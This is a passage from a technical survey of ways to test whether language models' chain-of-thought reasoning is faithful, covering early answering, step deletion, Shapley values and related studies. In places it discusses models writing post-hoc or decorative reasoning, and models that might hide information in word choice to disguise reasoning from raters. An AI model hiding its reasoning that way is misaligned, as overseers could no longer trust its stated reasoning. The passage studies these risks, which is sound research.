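6. Record how often the shortened chain leads to the original answer.

The chains had four sentences on average, and 89% had between three and six. The paper also tests chains by inserting mistakes into them, rewording them or replacing them with filler text.

A chain that fails the test may still be faithful, because post-hoc reasoning can correctly describe how the model reached its answer. Passing the test doesn't prove faithfulness either, since reasoning that changed the answer can describe the process wrongly. Lanham and colleagues claim only that reasoning has fewer ways to be unfaithful if it is not post-hoc.

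### The area over the curve

The results form a curve. The horizontal axis shows the share of the chain that was kept, and the vertical axis shows the match rate, which is how often the model gives its original answer. The curve ends at 100% because the original answer is the one the model gives with the full chain. The area over the curve (AOC), between the curve and the 100% line, is large when the answer keeps changing until late in the chain.

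Let s_k be the match rate when the model sees the first k of n sentences. With the trapezoidal rule, which joins neighbouring points by straight lines,

AOC = 1 − (1/n) × the sum, for k = 0 to n − 1, of (s_k + s_(k+1)) / 2

Suppose four-sentence chains have match rates of 0.50 with no sentences kept, 0.60 with one, 0.80 with two, 0.95 with three and 1.00 with all four. The averages of neighbouring rates are 0.55, 0.70, 0.875 and 0.975. Their mean is 0.775, so AOC is 1 − 0.775 = 0.225. Averaging the shortfalls at the four real cuts (0.50, 0.40, 0.20 and 0.05) would instead give 0.29, so the choice of rule matters for chains this short.

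Lanham and colleagues compute AOC separately for each chain length, then average the results, weighting each length by its share of the chains. If 60% of the chains had four sentences and an AOC of 0.225, and 40% had five sentences and an AOC of 0.30, the score for the task would be 0.255.

### Results by task

| Task | AOC (higher means the chain matters more) | Accuracy without chain (%) | Accuracy with chain (%) | Gain (points) |
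|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra word problems) | 0.44 | 28 | 43 | 15.3 |
| LogiQA (logic questions) | 0.26 | 42 | 43 | 1.0 |
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 0.12 | 68 | 71 | 3.8 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a text continues) | 0.12 | 71 | 66 | −4.7 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.11 | 59 | 63 | 4.4 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 0.07 | 82 | 84 | 2.7 |
| ARC Challenge (harder school science) | 0.05 | 88 | 90 | 2.3 |
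| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 96 | 96 | 0.8 |

The chain changed more than 60% of answers on AQuA but fewer than 10% on the three science sets at the bottom of the table. On AQuA, the match rate stayed low until the last two sentences of the chain.

A task's AOC is only weakly related to how much reasoning improves its accuracy. LogiQA gained only about one point from reasoning but has the second-highest AOC. HellaSwag lost almost five points and has a higher AOC than four tasks that gained. This can happen because AOC counts changed answers whether they change for better or worse. If reasoning corrects 20 answers out of 100 and spoils 19, accuracy rises by one point although 39 answers have changed.

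AOC follows accuracy without a chain much more closely. Except on TruthfulQA, AOC never rises as that accuracy rises. Lanham and colleagues suggest that the model relies more on its chain when it cannot do the task without one, which fits their finding that a smaller model changed its answer more often on most tasks. But a model with low confidence may also change its answer for trivial reasons. Without a chain, the 175-billion-parameter model got 28% on AQuA, where guessing among five options would get 20%, so many of its early answers were probably little better than guesses.

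### How AOC differs from AOPC

AOC looks like a version of AOPC, the averaged erasure score from ERASER, but the two differ in almost every detail:

| | AOPC for comprehensiveness | AOC for early answering |
|---|---|---|
| Order of removal | Most important tokens first | Last sentences first |
| Amount removed | Top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50% of tokens | Every number of sentences, up to the whole chain |
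| What the tester records | Drop in the predicted class's probability | Whether the answer changed |
| What the score evaluates | A ranking of tokens | The chains for a task |
| Baseline | Random ranking, averaged over ten runs | None reported |

The order of removal makes AOC depend on where the decisive sentence is. For example, in a set of four-sentence chains, one sentence might raise the match rate from 0.30 to 1.00 while the others have no effect. AOC is 0.09 if that sentence comes first in every chain and 0.61 if it comes last. A test that removed the most important sentence first would give the same result in both cases. A low AOC can therefore mean that the model ignored its chain, or that it did the essential work at the start and spent the rest checking it. The match rate for the empty chain distinguishes these explanations, since it would be high if the model ignored its chain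 but is only 0.30 in this example.

Like Basu and Chakraborty's test, AOC loses detail because it counts only changed answers. If the probability of option B falls from 0.99 to 0.45 and no other option gets above 0.30, B is still the answer, so AOC counts no change. With two options, a fall from 0.51 to 0.49 counts as a full change. Lanham and colleagues had the probabilities of all options, so they could have measured the drop directly.

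Early answering has no baseline, so it is hard to say what counts as a high score. We can't tell how much of AQuA's 0.44 comes from losing the end of the argument and how much from the model being easy to sway. A baseline like the random ranking of DeYoung and colleagues might keep the same number of sentences but pick them at random, or take them from a chain for another question. The highest realistic score also varies with the number of answer options. If a model guessed among five options until it saw the last of four sentences, its early answers would match its final answer about 20% of the time, and its AOC would be about 0.70. With four options, the AOC would be about 0.66.

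### One cut, two readings

A single cut can be described with either of the old scores. Write O for the opening that stays and E for the ending that goes. The drop in the answer's probability is

p(A | Q, O, E) − p(A | Q, O)

Cutting the chain short can be read as a sufficiency test of the opening, which the tester keeps, or as a comprehensiveness test of the ending, which the tester removes. The question stays in place in both readings. *LIFT* (2025) uses the comprehensiveness reading and measures the drop in log-probability when a step and everything after it are removed.

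In the example about Maya's pens, the model gave 15 a probability of 0.96 with the full chain and 0.40 with none. If it gives 0.90 after reading only "Four packs of 6 make 24 pens", the drop from the full chain is 0.06. That is a good sufficiency score for the opening, which was nearly enough on its own, and a poor comprehensiveness score for the ending, which added little. A report of such a score should therefore name the part it describes.

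Because the model still sees the question, the opening may also get credit for what the model could do without it. The stronger model in the earlier example gave 15 a probability of 0.94 from the question alone. If the opening raises this to 0.95, the drop from the full chain's 0.96 is only 0.01, so the opening looks even more sufficient although it contributed almost nothing. The null difference that Carton and colleagues used for classifiers helps here. The first model's opening recovers (0.90 − 0.40) / (0.96 − 0.40) = 0.89 of the difference between no chain and the full chain. The stronger model's opening recovers (0.95 − 0.94) / (0.96 − 0.94) = 0.50, but the whole difference is only 0.02, so the ratio hardly matters. Early answering already includes the empty chain, so this correction needs no extra runs.

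### Long reasoning traces

Reasoning models write much longer chains, often thousands of tokens, and put an end-of-thinking marker between the chain and the answer. Much of the recent work on cutting these chains short aims to reduce computation, but it uses the same procedure.

Han, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Models Have Thought Enough*, tested DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small open reasoning model, on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. They kept the first part of each chain, added a sentence saying there was now enough information, and recorded the answer the model then gave. With 75% of the chain, the model still correctly answered over 90% of the problems it had originally got right. With 50%, it still answered about three-quarters of them correctly, and with 25%, nearly half.

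Han and colleagues conclude that later steps contribute little. That is fair for the last quarter of the chain, but with the second half removed, the model failed about a quarter of the problems it had solved. Cutting the chain also corrected some wrong answers. AOC would count these as changed answers, and so as evidence that the missing text mattered, whereas the survival figures exclude them.

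Newer models show a similar pattern. *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* (Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2026) capped the reasoning of seven models on five multiple-choice benchmarks. Average accuracy was 53.4% with no reasoning, 65.5% with a cap of 500 tokens, 71.7% with 1,500, 75.0% with 4,000, and 76.9% with no cap. These averages include chains that ended before the cap and kept their normal answers. When the 1,500-token cap cut a chain short, the forced answer was right only 56.4% of the time.

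How early the answer settles depends heavily on the task. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) forced two large models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, to answer from partial chains. On MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of MMLU, these answers mostly agreed with the final one from the start. On GPQA-Diamond, a harder subset of GPQA, agreement began near chance and rose gradually. Another language model read the partial chains and judged whether an answer had emerged yet. On MMLU-Redux, this reader was far behind the forced answers early on, so the models could already give answers that their text had not revealed.

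Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, forced an answer after every sentence of reasoning and found that results for one small model, Qwen3-4B, varied widely by task. The answer never changed in 97.7% of cases where the model had to pick a software tool, 58.6% of multiple-choice questions, and 19.4% of mathematics problems. Their headline figure, that answers changed in 32% of queries, is an average that depends on the mix of tasks. On harder benchmarks, including GPQA-Diamond and a 2026 mathematics competition, models still wrote between 32% and 67% of their reasoning after the answer last changed. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) estimates the causal influence of steps at different positions and finds that a smaller share, the last 15–30% of the chain, has negligible influence.

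The last change of answer can be identified only after the chain ends, because the model may change its answer again. Datta and colleagues therefore trained a small classifier on the model's internal states to predict whether the current answer would be the final one. Stopping when the classifier's confidence was high saved about 500 tokens per query and lowered accuracy by less than two points.

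### What counts as settled

Forced answers are also unstable from one sentence to the next. In Datta and colleagues' data, Qwen3-4B's answer changed for at most three sentences and then changed back about twice per chain on multiple-choice questions and 3.4 times per chain on mathematics problems. They ignore these brief changes by accepting a new answer only after it has held for several sentences.

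A measure that relies on a single cut is vulnerable to such flips. *Drop the Act* (2026) defines the commitment point as the first cut at which the forced answer is correct, and treats every later step as performative, meaning written after the answer was available. For a chain of T steps with commitment point c, the performative share is

(T − c) / (T − 1)

Suppose a chain has 12 steps. The forced answer is right by luck after step 3, wrong after steps 4 to 8, and right from step 9 onwards. The formula gives 9/11, or 0.82. Counting from the step where the answer stopped changing would give 3/11, or 0.27. A pure guess among four options is right a quarter of the time, so lucky early answers will be common on hard multiple-choice questions.

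Scoring by correctness causes a different problem when it enters AOC itself. Sivakumaran, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution*, cut chains at every 20% of their length and recorded whether the forced answer was correct, not whether it matched the original. If a model is wrong at every cut, the question adds to the area over this curve although the chain changed nothing. Qwen3-14B's scores on four benchmarks were in exactly the reverse order of its accuracy:

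| Benchmark | AOC scored by correctness | Accuracy with full chain (%) |
|---|---|---|
| BIG-Bench Extra Hard (mixed reasoning) | 0.580 | 31.3 |
| ZebraLogicBench (logic puzzles) | 0.520 | 32.6 |
| MuSR (murder mysteries) | 0.332 | 65.8 |
| FOLIO (formal logic in plain language) | 0.284 | 75.3 |

Harder questions may well require more reasoning, but these scores cannot distinguish that from the model being wrong more often. The same doubt applies to some improvements from training. Sivakumaran and colleagues rewarded the model when other models continued from its partial chains and reached the same answer it had. On the logic puzzles, this reward alone raised AOC to 0.587 but lowered accuracy to 28.9%, so extra errors could account for some of the rise. Their full method, which adds separate training on correct answers, raised AOC to 0.566 and accuracy to 35.7%, so extra errors cannot explain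 that improvement.

Long chains may also state the answer early and then check it or try another approach. After that point the model can copy the answer, so a correct forced answer is not evidence that the model did computation it hadn't written down. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) addresses this on mathematics problems by recording, at each cut, both the model's accuracy and whether the kept text already contains the correct answer. High accuracy when the text does not contain the answer suggests that the model worked it out internally.

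### A forced answer may not reflect the kept text

A forced answer is sometimes worse than what the model could conclude from the part of the chain it saw, although early answering assumes the two match. Boppana and colleagues trained probes, which are small classifiers that predict the final answer from the model's internal states. In smaller versions of DeepSeek-R1, the probes became more accurate as the chain went on, while forced answers did not improve. Boppana and colleagues suggest that the interruption may be the cause, because a sudden request for an answer is unlike anything the model would have written at that point. If so, AOC is too high for these models, because some answers changed due to the interruption rather than the missing text.

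Wang, Xue and colleagues found that a different model could often do better with the same partial chain. They gave the last 1,000 or so tokens before the cut to Jev, a model that chooses among options without writing any text. With a cap of 1,500 tokens, Jev's accuracy on the cut chains was 8.6 percentage points higher than that of the forced answers. Part of this advantage came from Jev's own knowledge, since it scored 68.0% from the questions alone, compared with 53.4% for the reasoning models. That knowledge affects the comparison less on MedXpertQA, a hard medical benchmark on which Jev scored only 32.2% without a chain. With the 1,500-token cap, it scored 49.9% there, compared with 47.5% for forced answering. The partial chains therefore contained a lot that Jev could use, but the forced answers had missed little of it.

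A forced answer can also be better than the kept text warrants, because the model may keep reasoning before it answers. Koh, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *‹/think› Doesn't Stop Reasoning*, studied two methods that stop a chain early by inserting the end-of-thinking marker. Some models went on reasoning in the space meant for the answer and later wrote a second marker, which they call spurious termination. This happened in 33.9% and 22.8% of cases with QwQ-32B under the two methods, and in 16.3% and 28.4% with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, but in under 3% with two other models. It never happened when a model had ended its chain by itself.

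The extra text contained self-corrections such as "Wait", and it was longer when the cut removed more reasoning. On mathematics problems, the DeepSeek model wrote a second marker in about 40% of cases when the cut removed at least 90% of the chain, and rarely when the cut removed less than 20%.

This continued reasoning helped the model answer correctly. On 99 mathematics problems where the DeepSeek model had kept reasoning after the marker, it got 91.9% right. Koh and colleagues then strengthened its attention to the marker, which made it stop properly in most of these cases, and accuracy fell to 79.8%. In an early-answering test, such a model would partly rebuild the missing reasoning before answering, so its answers would match the original too often, especially when most of the chain had been cut, and AOC would be too low.

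Koh and colleagues reduced the DeepSeek model's rate of spurious termination from 16.3% to 0.1% by putting a phrase announcing the final answer before the marker. Lanham and colleagues' original procedure avoids the problem altogether, because it reads the probabilities of the options at the first token of the answer, before the model can continue. Testers who let the model write freely after a cut can at least check how much text comes before the answer.

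## Step deletion, or removing one step at a time

Early answering cannot isolate a step in the middle of a chain, because every cut also removes the steps after it. Step deletion removes only that step. *FaithCoT-Bench* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the test as deleting selected steps and checking whether the answer changes. The benchmark consists of more than 1,000 chains that two experts labelled as faithful or unfaithful. The released data also include a graded step-removal score, which *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) compares with the experts' labels.

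A graded score of this kind, the leave-one-out score, averages the change in the answer's probability over all single deletions:

leave-one-out score = (1/n) × the sum, for i = 1 to n, of |p(A | Q, C) − p(A | Q, C without s_i)|

Here n is the number of steps and s_i is step i. Suppose a model gives its answer a probability of 0.96 after a four-step chain. Removing steps 1, 2, 3 and 4 one at a time changes the probability to 0.95, 0.60, 0.97 and 0.90. The absolute changes are 0.01, 0.36, 0.01 and 0.06, so the score is 0.44 / 4 = 0.11.

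### How the score differs from comprehensiveness

The comprehensiveness test removes every step of a chain at once, while the leave-one-out test removes one step at a time. The remaining steps can often make up for a single missing step, so a chain can have high comprehensiveness and a leave-one-out score close to zero.

Step deletion also differs from comprehensiveness, which can be negative, by taking the absolute value of each change. In the example above, deleting step 3 raised the probability by 0.01 and deleting step 1 lowered it by 0.01, and both count equally. This makes sense if the aim is to find out whether the model used a step at all, since a misleading step can affect the answer too. But small random changes then add up instead of cancelling out, so even a chain the model ignores will score slightly above zero.

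The average also includes steps that nobody claimed were important, such as "Let me think about this". If a chain has two steps and deleting either changes the probability by 0.40, the score is 0.40. Adding eight sentences of filler lowers it to 0.08, even though the model relies on the two useful steps as much as before. Comparing models that write chains of different lengths is therefore risky unless the tester also reports the largest single change.

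### Two steps that state the same fact

Single deletions can miss a fact that the chain states twice. Suppose a weak model writes this chain for the question about Maya's pens:

1. Four packs of 6 make 24 pens.
2. Checking: 6 + 6 + 6 + 6 = 24.
3. Now take away the 9 she gave away.

The model gives 15 a probability of 0.90 with the full chain, 0.89 without step 1, 0.89 without step 2 and 0.86 without step 3. The leave-one-out score is (0.01 + 0.01 + 0.04) / 3 = 0.02, which suggests that the chain hardly matters. But without both step 1 and step 2, the probability of 15 falls to 0.20 and the model answers 13. The model needed the total of 24, which it could get from either step.

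The same problem arose with the film review, where "I would see it again" still conveyed the message of the erased words. It is probably worse in chains, because each step builds on earlier ones and often repeats their results. Shen and colleagues call tests that edit a chain unreliable when the reasoning contains redundancy. Li, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Interventional Step Credit*, note that later steps may still contain what the deleted step supplied, and that a model allowed to rewrite them may compensate for the loss. They adjust the model's weights, rather than the text, to make it less likely to write the step, which requires separate training for each step tested.

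Deleting steps in groups would reveal the redundancy in the pen example. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) uses a simple form of this, defining redundancy as the largest share of steps that can be cut from the end of a chain while the model still answers correctly. This takes little compute, but it cannot detect repetition within the steps that remain. Deleting each pair of steps in turn would detect it, unless the chain states the same fact three times. A chain of 20 steps has 190 pairs and 1,048,576 possible subsets, so testing every group is impractical for long chains.

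### Shapley values and their cost

Shapley values, which come from game theory, divide the credit for a joint result among the contributors. Applied to a chain, the method considers every order in which the steps could be added, and credits each step with its average effect at the moment it is added. Let v(S) be the answer's probability when the model sees only the steps in the set S. The credit of step i is

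φ_i = the sum, over all sets S without step i, of (|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n!) × (v(S with step i) − v(S))

where |S| is the number of steps in S. If step 3 of the pen chain always stays in place, only two orders remain. When step 1 comes first, it raises the probability from 0.20 to 0.89, and when it comes after step 2, from 0.89 to 0.90. Its credit is (0.69 + 0.01) / 2 = 0.35. Step 2 gets the same, and together they account for the whole drop of 0.70.

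Gao (2023), in *Shapley value attribution in chain of thought*, proposed using Shapley values for language models because a model's output may depend on the most common value among several places in its text. Changing one of three matching numbers then has little effect, while Shapley values give each number a third of the credit. Gao replaced numbers with underscores instead of deleting steps, and measured the effect on later numbers in the chain as well as on the answer. In one example chain, the credit was more spread out for more capable models. Its average entropy, which is higher when more numbers share the credit, was 0.80 for an early GPT-3 model, 0.97 for GPT-3.5 and 1.13 for GPT-4. One example is weak evidence, but if the pattern holds generally, single deletions underestimate the role of the chain most in the strongest models.

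Shapley values also correct the opposite error, in which single deletions count the same drop twice. If two steps are useless without each other, deleting either one causes the full drop of 0.70, but Shapley values again give each step 0.35. Leave-one-out can also misassign credit outside chains. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports a case with cooperating language models where three roles should have received credits of 3, 11 and 0, but leave-one-out gave them 0, 8 and 0.

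The drawback is the amount of computation, since exact values need a result for every subset of steps. Gao limited the analysis to numbers for this reason. *SalaMAnder* (2025) reduces the number of units by grouping tokens into mathematical expressions, and evaluates a random sample of subsets. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, by Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues, instead fits a causal model of how each unit of the chain affects the later ones. The number of runs this needs grows only in proportion to the number of units.

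Even exact Shapley values are computed mostly from chains full of gaps, which the model would never write. A commenter on Gao's post also objected that Shapley values allow any order, whereas the order of text matters. Shapley values also don't identify redundant steps. *Quantifying Model Uniqueness in Heterogeneous AI Ecosystems* (2026) proves this for two identical contributors, each of which gets a credit of ½ although either could be dropped. Comparing a step's Shapley value with its single-deletion effect is more informative. In the pen example, step 1 has a credit of 0.35 and a single-deletion effect of 0.01, which shows that it carries useful information that is also available elsewhere.

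### Deleted, corrupted or replaced

Studies of single steps differ in how they edit the step and what they leave unchanged. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, mostly corrupt the numbers in a step. Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, delete steps one after another until no more can be removed.

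| Method | Edit to the step | Earlier steps | Later steps | Answer the result is compared with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out score | Deleted | Unchanged | Unchanged | The model's original answer |
| Zhao and colleagues | Numbers corrupted (deleted if it has none) | Unchanged in one comparison, corrupted in the other | Left out | The model's original answer |
| Yu and colleagues | Replaced | Unchanged | Written afresh | The correct answer |
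| Nikankin and colleagues | Deleted for good if the answer survives | Unchanged, apart from earlier deletions | Unchanged, apart from earlier deletions | The correct answer |
| Basu and Chakraborty | Deleted | Unchanged | Unchanged | The model's original answer |

*Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* also corrupts a step and cuts off everything after it. Corruption barely changes the text's length or wording, so the result looks less odd than a chain with a gap. But it also introduces false information, and an unchanged answer is hard to interpret. The model may not have used the step, or it may have corrected the wrong number as if it were a typo, as another commenter on Gao's post suggested.

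### The True Thinking Score

The closest counterpart of comprehensiveness and sufficiency for a single step is the True Thinking Score (TTS) of Zhao and colleagues. It tests each step twice, once with the preceding steps intact and once with them corrupted. The procedure is:

1. Record the answer A that the model gives after the full chain.
2. Take a step s and the steps before it, c. Make a corrupted version of the step, s′, by changing each number by 1, 2 or 3 in either direction. If the step contains no numbers, delete it instead.
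3. Make a corrupted version of the preceding steps, c′, by changing their numbers in the same way.
4. Give the model each of the four combinations, followed by "The final result is", and read off the probability of A. The later steps are always left out.

The score averages the size of the step's effect in the two settings:

necessity = p(A | Q, c, s) − p(A | Q, c, s′)

sufficiency = p(A | Q, c′, s) − p(A | Q, c′, s′)

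TTS = ½ × (|necessity| + |sufficiency|)

For the checking step in the pen example, the four probabilities of 15 might be:

| | Step intact | Step corrupted |
|---|---|---|
| Preceding steps intact | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Preceding steps corrupted | 0.70 | 0.10 |

Necessity is 0.02, because the first calculation already supplied the total. Sufficiency is 0.60, because the model uses the check when that calculation is wrong. TTS, the average of the two, is 0.31. A test that only left the preceding steps intact would have scored the check at 0.02.

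The question stays in place for both terms. The necessity term resembles comprehensiveness for a one-step rationale. The sufficiency term is less like ERASER's sufficiency, where lower scores are better. Zhao and colleagues measure how much an intact step gains over a corrupted one when the surrounding steps are damaged, so a higher score means the step contributed more. This is closer to the normalised sufficiency of Carton and colleagues, which also measures a gain, over a baseline without the rationale.

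Zhao and colleagues applied the score to eleven open models with between 1.5 billion and about a trillion parameters, mostly on mathematics. They call steps with a very low score decorative. On MATH, a collection of competition problems, nearly 60% of Qwen3.6-35B's steps had a TTS of 0.005 or less, as did about 35% of steps from Kimi-K2.6, the largest model, and nearly 30% from Nemotron3-Super-120B, which had the highest average score. High scores were rare. For a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 on AIME, a harder American competition, the average was around 0.03 and only 6.4% of steps scored above 0.3. Most low-scoring steps were calculations, but some were steps in which the model appeared to check its work.

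Some of these steps may be less decorative than their scores suggest. Because the model has to answer right after the step, a step that prepares for later work can score low even if the solution depends on it. Defining a variable, for example, may not bring the model closer to an answer until several steps later. Li and colleagues raise this objection to methods that track progress towards the answer, and it applies here too. This effect may also partly explain why later steps scored higher on average.

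A pruning experiment addresses the worry about redundancy. Zhao and colleagues removed the lowest-scoring steps from Nemotron3-Super-120B's chains and asked the model to answer from what was left. Removing up to half of the steps preserved most of its accuracy, while removing the highest-scoring steps quickly damaged it. If the low-scoring steps had mainly been backing each other up, removing them together should have done more harm. Training Nemotron3-Nano-30B on 300 pruned chains shortened its reasoning on MATH from 732 to 488 tokens, with accuracy unchanged at 88%. (The abstract gives the reduction as 66%, but that is roughly the share that remained.)

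They also tested whether TTS is better than deletion at identifying a difference in the model's internal states. They averaged these states over high-scoring steps and over low-scoring steps, and took the difference between the two averages. Adding this difference to the states of a corrupted step should make the model follow the error it had been ignoring. On AMC, another mathematics competition, this turned 55.0% of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's right answers wrong, compared with 1.5% for a difference based on deletion scores and 4.0% for a random vector. The gap was much smaller for a Llama model, at 17.6% for TTS and 10.5% for deletion. In a separate comparison on MATH, using the necessity term alone lowered the rate from 38.0% to 10.0%, so testing with corrupted preceding steps seems to add information. But this evidence is indirect, because a score can be good at finding a direction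 that steers the model without being right about each step.

### Replacing a step and continuing from there

Yu and colleagues use the probability of necessity and sufficiency (PNS), a quantity from the theory of causation. For a step, it is the probability that the original chain gives the correct answer and that an altered chain does not. The altered chain keeps the earlier steps, puts something else in place of the tested step, and continues with newly written later steps. If the original chain certainly gives the correct answer, then

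PNS = 1 − p(correct answer | altered chain)

The procedure uses only chains that reach the correct answer. For each step, a model generates several altered versions, and a second model evaluates each version, including whether its reasoning is coherent. The step's probability of necessity and sufficiency (PNS) is 1 minus the average verdict, so if 3 of 10 versions pass, PNS is 0.70. The procedure goes through the chain one step at a time, keeping each step whose PNS is above a chosen threshold.

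This tests whether the solution needs the step, not whether the model used it. If another route leads to the same answer, the step counts as unnecessary even if the model relied on it the first time. The result also depends on what replaces the step, which the paper describes in two ways. Its definition uses an incorrect version of the step, while its procedure removes the step's content and has a model write an alternative with a different meaning. An incorrect version tests whether the model can recover from an error, so a high value might only mean that the error was convincing.

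Many steps turned out to be dispensable:

| Model | Benchmark | Steps before and after pruning | Accuracy before and after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-72B | GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 8.1 → 2.0 | 90.0 → 97.0 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | MATH500 | 9.2 → 5.1 | 82.6 → 87.4 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | AIME | 12.5 → 12.3 | 16.7 → 23.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | MATH500 | 29.7 → 6.1 | 93.2 → 97.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | AIME | 157.8 → 68.3 | 79.2 → 92.6 |

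The gains in accuracy are weak evidence about the models, because the procedure has access to the correct answers. A fairer test uses the pruned chains as worked examples in the prompt for new questions. Compared with ordinary examples, the pruned ones cut DeepSeek-V3's reasoning on GSM8K from 157 to 52 tokens and raised its accuracy from 97.6% to 99.9%. With Qwen-2.5-72B on MATH500, accuracy fell from 84.0% to 81.2%.

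### How few steps are enough

Nikankin and colleagues look for a core, a small set of the original steps that still leads to the correct answer but no longer does if any one of them is removed. They tested five reasoning models with between 1.5 and 20 billion parameters on MATH500 and HARP, a larger set of mathematics problems. They kept only problems that a model solved with its chain and failed at least four times out of five without it. This filter avoids a weakness of most deletion tests, since a model that doesn't need its chain will still answer correctly whichever steps are deleted.

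They also removed steps that give the answer away by themselves, and cut each chain at the earliest point from which the model could answer. From what remained, they deleted steps one at a time, and made each deletion permanent if the shortened chain passed two tests. Sufficiency here is the share of five sampled answers that are correct. Attainability measures how natural the remaining text is for the model:

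attainability = 1 − (PPL(remaining steps) − PPL(full chain)) / (PPL(direct answer) − PPL(full chain))

PPL stands for perplexity, which is high when the model assigns a text low probability. Suppose perplexity is 2 for the full chain, 10 for stating the answer directly and 3 for the remaining steps. Attainability is then 1 − 1/8 = 0.875. Both measures had to be at least 0.8. Without the second measure, the shortest sufficient chain might contain only the answer.

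Permanent deletion handles redundancy better than testing each step separately. In the pen example, either the calculation or the check can be deleted, and whichever remains becomes necessary. But the result depends on the order of deletion, so a step outside the core may be just as good as one inside it. Nikankin and colleagues could not feasibly try every subset, so they compared three ways of choosing the order. One used gradients to estimate how much each step influenced later ones, another asked the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro to rank the steps, and the third was random.

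With gradients, the core was 18% to 31% of the shortened chain, depending on the model and dataset. With random order, it was 22% to 33%, and for one model on HARP it was smaller than with gradients. Gemini's ranking did worst, at 31% to 43%, and was worse than random order in all ten comparisons. So most steps can be removed, but the small advantage of gradients over random order suggests that many different cores would work. Gemini's results also show how little a reader can tell about a step's importance from the text. Small classifiers trained on the models' internal states could distinguish core steps from removable ones at least 80% of the time, before the model had written the later steps. Gemini, working from the text, was right at most 60% of the time.

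### Decorative steps and the redundancy defence

Basu and Chakraborty combine their two measures, the share of single deletions that change the answer and the share of steps that recover it alone, in one score:

step-level reasoning capacity = necessity × (1 − sufficiency)

Basu and Chakraborty tested 16 large models, including commercial ones, on up to six tasks. On GSM8K, deleting a step changed the answer in 8.8% of cases for GPT-5.4, 3.6% for DeepSeek-V3.2, 87.5% for o4-mini and 91.3% for a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. They conclude that reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, rather than long reasoning alone, makes steps matter. The difference between the two DeepSeek models fits this conclusion. Grok-4's reasoning mode is weaker evidence because its developer has not said how it trained the model, and the study inferred from the model's behaviour that it lacked such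 training.

Some of the sentiment results are hard to believe. With only two labels, a model that guessed would recover its original answer about half the time. Yet a single step recovered o4-mini's answer in only 1.6% of cases, and deleting one changed it in 88.3%. Figures like these would result if the study counted unreadable or missing answers as changes. Kimi-K2.5 was right on only 3% of sentiment questions without a chain, and on none when rechecked with three differently worded prompts. Basu and Chakraborty take this as proof that it cannot answer without reasoning, but a model that didn't know the answers would be right about half the time.

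Basu and Chakraborty call reasoning genuine if the chain improves accuracy and single steps matter, decorative if neither is true, and scaffolding if the chain helps but single steps do not. Their main example of scaffolding is Kimi on GSM8K, where accuracy rose from 2% to 96% with a chain but deleting a step changed only 1.4% of answers. They conclude that the particular steps are arbitrary. But the model may need a result that several steps state, and if the 2% figure is accurate, that redundancy would produce the same pattern.

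They reject redundancy as an explanation for the lowest scores. They argue that if a chain contains k independent routes to the answer, deleting a step can disrupt at most 1/k of them, so necessity is at most 1/k. GPT-5.4's necessity of 0.1% on sentiment would then require at least 1,000 routes, which is absurd. But 1/k is only an upper limit. If each route is enough by itself, two routes already bring necessity down to zero, as the pen example shows, so a very low score is compatible with very little redundancy.

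Their experiment with artificial tasks is more helpful because it varies how many cues a text contains and whether they agree. Three models with mostly decorative chains judged reviews with either a single cue or conflicting cues, such as terrible acting but a beautiful story. Deleting a step changed the answer in 3% to 18% of single-cue cases and 28% to 35% of conflicting-cue cases. When the steps supported different answers, the remaining ones could less often make up for the missing one.

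## Paraphrase, inserted mistakes and filler text

Early answering and step deletion take text away. A tester can also replace text, which makes it possible to choose what the chain keeps. Lanham and colleagues introduced three replacements, each aimed at a different way for a chain to be unfaithful:

| Edit | What it keeps | What it changes | Hypothesis under test | Good result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
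| Paraphrase | Meaning | Wording | The wording carries information that readers cannot see | Accuracy stays the same |
| Filler text | Length | All content | The model only needs extra tokens to compute over | Accuracy is no better than without a chain |
| Inserted mistake | Earlier steps | The truth of one step | The answer was settled before the reasoning | The answer changes |

For mistakes, as for comprehensiveness, a large effect is the good result, but a paraphrase should make no difference at all.

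### Rewording the chain

A model could learn to store useful information in its word choice or punctuation. Lanham and colleagues name two training pressures that might cause this. One is a reward for correct answers combined with a hidden penalty for length, and the other is a reward for disguising reasoning that raters dislike. Rewording the chain should destroy any such code and leave the stated argument intact. The test works like this:

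1. Take the first sentence of a chain, then the first two, and so on, as in early answering.
2. Have a language model reword this opening without showing it the question. If it knew the question, it might steer the reasoning towards the correct answer.
3. Let the tested model continue from the reworded opening to the end of the chain, and ask for its answer.
4. Compare accuracy with that of the original chains.

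The paraphrase test rewords only the opening of the chain of thought, because the model's answer nearly always appears near the end. A reworded version of "The correct answer is choice (C)" still contains C, so the model could just copy it.

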